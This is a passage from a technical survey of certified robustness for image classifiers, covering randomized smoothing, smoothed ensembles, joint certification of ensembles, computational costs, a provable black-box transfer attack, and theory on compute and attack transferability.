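where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and 0.99 gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof asks how badly $f$ could behave, given $p$. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst possible $f$ makes all its errors on the side towards which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the move, the probability of the original class is

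$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other $f$ with the same $p$ does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary does fail just beyond it.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which may be a forest, a hard majority vote or an ensemble that draws its members at random. Masked or missing gradients therefore do not weaken the result.

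Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that class comes up.
3. Calculate a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

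Defences that merely add noise to the input leave out the count and the bound, so they come without a radius.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change a single pixel by 255 levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

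A deployed classifier may receive an image that has already been perturbed. The certificate still helps, because the classifier would assign the same class to any original image within the certified radius of the received one. But an attacker can choose a perturbation that shrinks the radius or makes the classifier abstain.

### Why averaging members enlarges the radius

For a fixed σ, the radius depends only on how consistently $f$ classifies the input under noise. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses as $f$ an ensemble that averages the logits of $k$ networks differing only in their random seeds.

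Suppose that, for one image, each member's margin varies under noise with variance $s^2$, and the margins of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the average margin is then

$$\frac{k s^2 + k(k-1)\rho s^2}{k^2} = s^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}.$$

For ten members and ρ = 0.5, the ensemble's variance is 0.55 times that of a single member. Adding more members cannot reduce this factor below ρ.

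If there are two classes and the margin is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $p = \Phi(m/s)$ and the radius is $\sigma m/s$. Multiplying the variance by 0.55 makes the radius 35% larger. For an image with $p = 0.90$, $p$ would rise to about 0.96, and the radius at σ = 0.5 would grow from 0.64 to 0.86. If $m$ is negative, averaging makes the wrong answer more consistent.

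ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS must withstand an attacker who looks for errors the members share. Here the noise is random, so training the members with different seeds varies them enough to help.

Averaging more members raises $p$ itself, while classifying more noisy copies only brings the estimated bound closer to the true $p$. In one example, Horváth and colleagues calculated that going from one network to 50 would increase the expected radius by 191%, compared with 28% for using 50 times as many noisy copies with one network.

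The table shows their certified accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, using ResNet-110 networks. "Consistency" training also penalises different predictions for noisy copies of the same image. "Adversarial" training uses perturbations computed against the smoothed classifier.

| Training | Networks | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
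| Noise only | 10 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial | 10 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Averaging networks helps most when they were trained with noise alone. The other two training methods already make a single network more consistent under noise, so an ensemble has less variance to remove. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-50s with consistency training reached a certified accuracy of 28.6% at a radius of 2.0 and 20.2% at 3.0, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 19% and 12%.

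### Smoothed ensembles since 2025

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) smooths an ensemble of five networks, each trained on the softened predictions of a teacher network. One version combines the members by a geometric median, which a single extreme member cannot shift far. On CIFAR-10, this version certified 51% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 25% at 1.0, compared with 37% and 15% for one smoothed network.

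This clearly improves on a weak baseline. In 2021, Horváth and colleagues had already used ten networks to certify at least 52% at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and up to 38.8% at radius 1.0. Sadig and colleagues also tried training each member with a different amount of noise to make them less alike, but the version without this step did best at both radii.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a network to choose the noise level σ separately for each image, because a small σ suits small radii and a large σ suits large ones. An attacker could change an ordinary network's choice by perturbing the image, and the theorem for a fixed σ would then no longer apply. They therefore smooth this network as well and certify that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of that radius and the classifier's certified radius at the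 chosen σ.

The choosing network can also send each image to one of several expert classifiers, making the system an ensemble that uses one member at a time. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues found that better experts improved the combined result.

On ImageNet, the adaptive method with a single fine-tuned classifier certified 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. The same kind of classifier without fine-tuning, at a fixed σ of 0.5, certified more at both radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but nothing at 2.0, where the adaptive method certified 17.0%. The adaptive method is therefore a compromise between noise levels, and a user who cares about only one radius may do better with a fixed σ.

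These classifiers remove noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image with a network of 305 million parameters. At σ = 1.0, one of them certified 47.8% of images at a radius of 0.5, against 40.2% for Horváth and colleagues' three ResNet-50s. At a radius of 2.0, the three ResNet-50s certified more, 28.6% against 24.0%, though they had ten times as many noisy copies per image. A stronger base classifier can therefore matter as much as averaging several classifiers.

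Smoothing can also certify a majority vote in which both the input and the network's weights receive random noise, and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) derives a radius for such a vote.

### Certifying the members together

In *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, Jonas and Evans (2020) certify ensembles without adding noise. Their main method, which Wong and Kolter developed for single networks, computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce within the budget. If the correct class has the highest score throughout that region, the certificate holds with certainty. The region can also include outputs the network cannot produce, so the method sometimes fails to certify a robust image.

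The simplest way to certify an ensemble is to certify its members one by one. A majority vote of five members is safe if three of them are certified. If the ensemble answers only when all members agree, one certified member rules out a wrong answer, although an attacker may still force a refusal.

Certifying members separately fails to certify inputs where each member has adversarial examples but no single perturbation fools enough members at once. Jonas and Evans therefore treat an ensemble that averages its members' outputs as one large network, with the average as its last layer, and certify that network. The certificate also rules out a unanimous error, because if every member scored the same wrong class highest, the average would too. It does not cover a majority vote, since two confident members of a five-member ensemble can keep the average right while the other three are narrowly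 wrong.

The table shows results on MNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The refusal rates are for unaltered images.

| Members | Certified, average | Certified, unanimity | Refused, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

The figures in the unanimity column come from certifying each member separately, so joint certification added at most 1.2 points. Most of the gain over a single network seems to come from specialisation. Jonas and Evans trained each member of the ten-member ensemble to resist perturbations of one digit only, and each member of the five-member ensemble to resist perturbations of two digits.

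Specialisation also explains why almost no images could be certified for a majority vote of five classifiers. The method that certifies each classifier separately needs three of them to be certified, but only one was trained to be robust on any given digit.

*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) chooses the weights in an ensemble's average to maximise the certified margin, noting that equal weights do not guarantee a better margin when the ensemble has few members.

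### The price of a certificate

Smoothing with normal noise certifies an $L_2$ radius, while most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 have an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with an $L_2$ length of up to 1.74. Horváth and colleagues' adversarially trained ensemble certified 25.0% of images at a radius of 1.75, so at least a quarter of the images are safe from every attack within that $L_\infty$ budget. In the best result under actual attack, about 73% of images withstood the attacks tried, but this doesn't prove that they would withstand others.

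On ImageNet, the conversion cannot certify any image at a budget of 4/255. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that budget allows a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of about 6.1. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same class, the procedure can certify an $L_2$ radius of only about 3.8σ, and σ was at most 1.0 in these experiments.

Attacks beyond the certified radius do succeed. Sadig and colleagues computed perturbations on one member at a time with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, and these fooled one version of their ensemble 46% of the time. This is consistent with the certificates, because such perturbations can have an $L_2$ length of 1.66. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the guarantees of smoothing as covering additive perturbations. Rotating an image slightly can change many pixel values by large amounts and so fall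 outside the radius.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had 67% accuracy on unaltered images at a noise level of σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies.

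Horváth and colleagues reduce the computation for users who need only one particular radius. They start with 100 copies and increase to 1,000, 10,000 and then 120,000 only while the result is unclear, with a stricter confidence level at each stage to allow for the repeated tests. They also skip the remaining ensemble members when the first five agree. Together, these steps made certification 67 times as fast at a radius of 0.25 and 12 times as fast at 1.5.

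*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues' method, which counts the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, doesn't need this approximation.

Each smoothing certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so we would expect at most about one false certificate in 1,000. This chance comes from the random copies, and an attack that fixes δ before the sampling cannot increase it.

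A classifier's accuracy under transfer attacks within the certified radius should never fall below its certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) confirms this for a smoothed classifier of network traffic, whose measured robustness exceeded its certified accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The test was weak because it ran PGD on an XGBoost surrogate, which has no useful gradient of its own. The gaps are also somewhat inflated, since measured robustness counts only the records that the classifier got right before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all records.

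### A black-box attack with a proof

Attackers can have guarantees too. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, give conditions under which a transfer attack must find an adversarial example for a model that returns only labels:

1. Query the target on a few hundred images close to the chosen one, and train a surrogate on its answers.
2. Compute an adversarial example on the surrogate, using FGSM with momentum, and submit it to the target.
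3. If the target makes the same error, stop. Otherwise, add the example to the training data with the target's answer.
4. Shrink the search region around the latest example and train the surrogate again.

The width of the new search region is a fixed fraction $t$ of the distance between the last two examples, so the region keeps shrinking. The surrogate has just learned the target's answer at the centre of that region. If it gives this answer with a lead of more than $2\kappa$ over every other class, and none of its scores changes by more than $\gamma$ per unit of distance, its prediction cannot change within a distance $\kappa/\gamma$ of the centre. Once the region is smaller than that, it contains no adversarial examples for the surrogate.

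The lemma assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, so one of the examples must have transferred before this point. With an initial budget of ε, that happens within about

$$\frac{\ln(\varepsilon\gamma/\kappa)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds. All the assumptions concern the surrogate, and an attacker can check them only as the attack proceeds.

The lemma's conditions cannot all hold inside a certified radius, because the target has no adversarial example there. At some point the surrogate would fail to fit the target's outputs with enough confidence, or the attack on the surrogate would fail. The lemma is therefore compatible with the certificate.

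Chistyakova and Pautov used $t = 0.99$. If $\varepsilon\gamma/\kappa$ were 100, the bound would be about 458 rounds. On ImageNet the attack used about 490 queries per image, 300 of them for the first training set. The remaining 190 would reach the bound only if $\varepsilon\gamma/\kappa$ were below about 7, so the attack may often succeed well before the guarantee applies.

The attack succeeded on all 100 test images for each undefended target. When it had access only to labels, the average largest pixel change on ImageNet was 0.153 for a ResNet-50 and 0.165 for a vision transformer. HopSkipJump needed changes of 0.361 and 0.563 with a similar number of queries. But even the smaller changes are about ten times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, or 0.016, so the experiment provides little evidence about attacks at that budget.

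### Computing power and transfer

A more general result concerns attackers with much more computing power than defenders. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, define a transferable attack as a single procedure that produces inputs without seeing the defender's model. For an attack to qualify, every defender below a certain size must get most of these inputs wrong, up to a chosen error level, and be unable to tell them from natural ones.

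They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has either such an attack or a defence. The stronger side needs roughly the square of the other side's computing power. Ignoring constant factors, an attacker with $10^{12}$ operations would face defenders with well under $10^6$. The defence is an accurate model with a rule that flags suspicious inputs. Every sufficiently small attacker either causes few errors or changes how often the rule flags inputs.

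The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random among a limited number of programs. If the attackers win, their random mixture is the transferable attack. If the defenders win, their mixture becomes part of the flagging rule, which also checks whether the mixture and the published model disagree.

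One example uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Each input contains a visible bit and an encrypted bit, and the correct label is the encrypted one. In natural inputs the two bits are equal, so a classifier can learn to copy the visible bit. An attacker can make the two bits independent. Without breaking the encryption, no defender can detect the change or predict the label better than by guessing.

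The attacker in this theory may submit any input, not only a small perturbation of a natural one, so the result does not conflict with a certified radius. The result also proves that an attack or a defence exists, but does not show which exists for a task such as CIFAR-10.

The proof needs each input to have a single correct label, because otherwise a disagreement would not reveal an error. For generative tasks, where many answers can be valid, Gluch and colleagues construct an example with neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. The construction relies on several cryptographic assumptions. Whether a quadratic advantage would be enough for generative tasks remains open.

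In the same example, a defender who can compute after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model published under the same training limit. Gluch and colleagues count randomised smoothing as partly this kind of defence, since it can classify noisy copies of the input after the input arrives.
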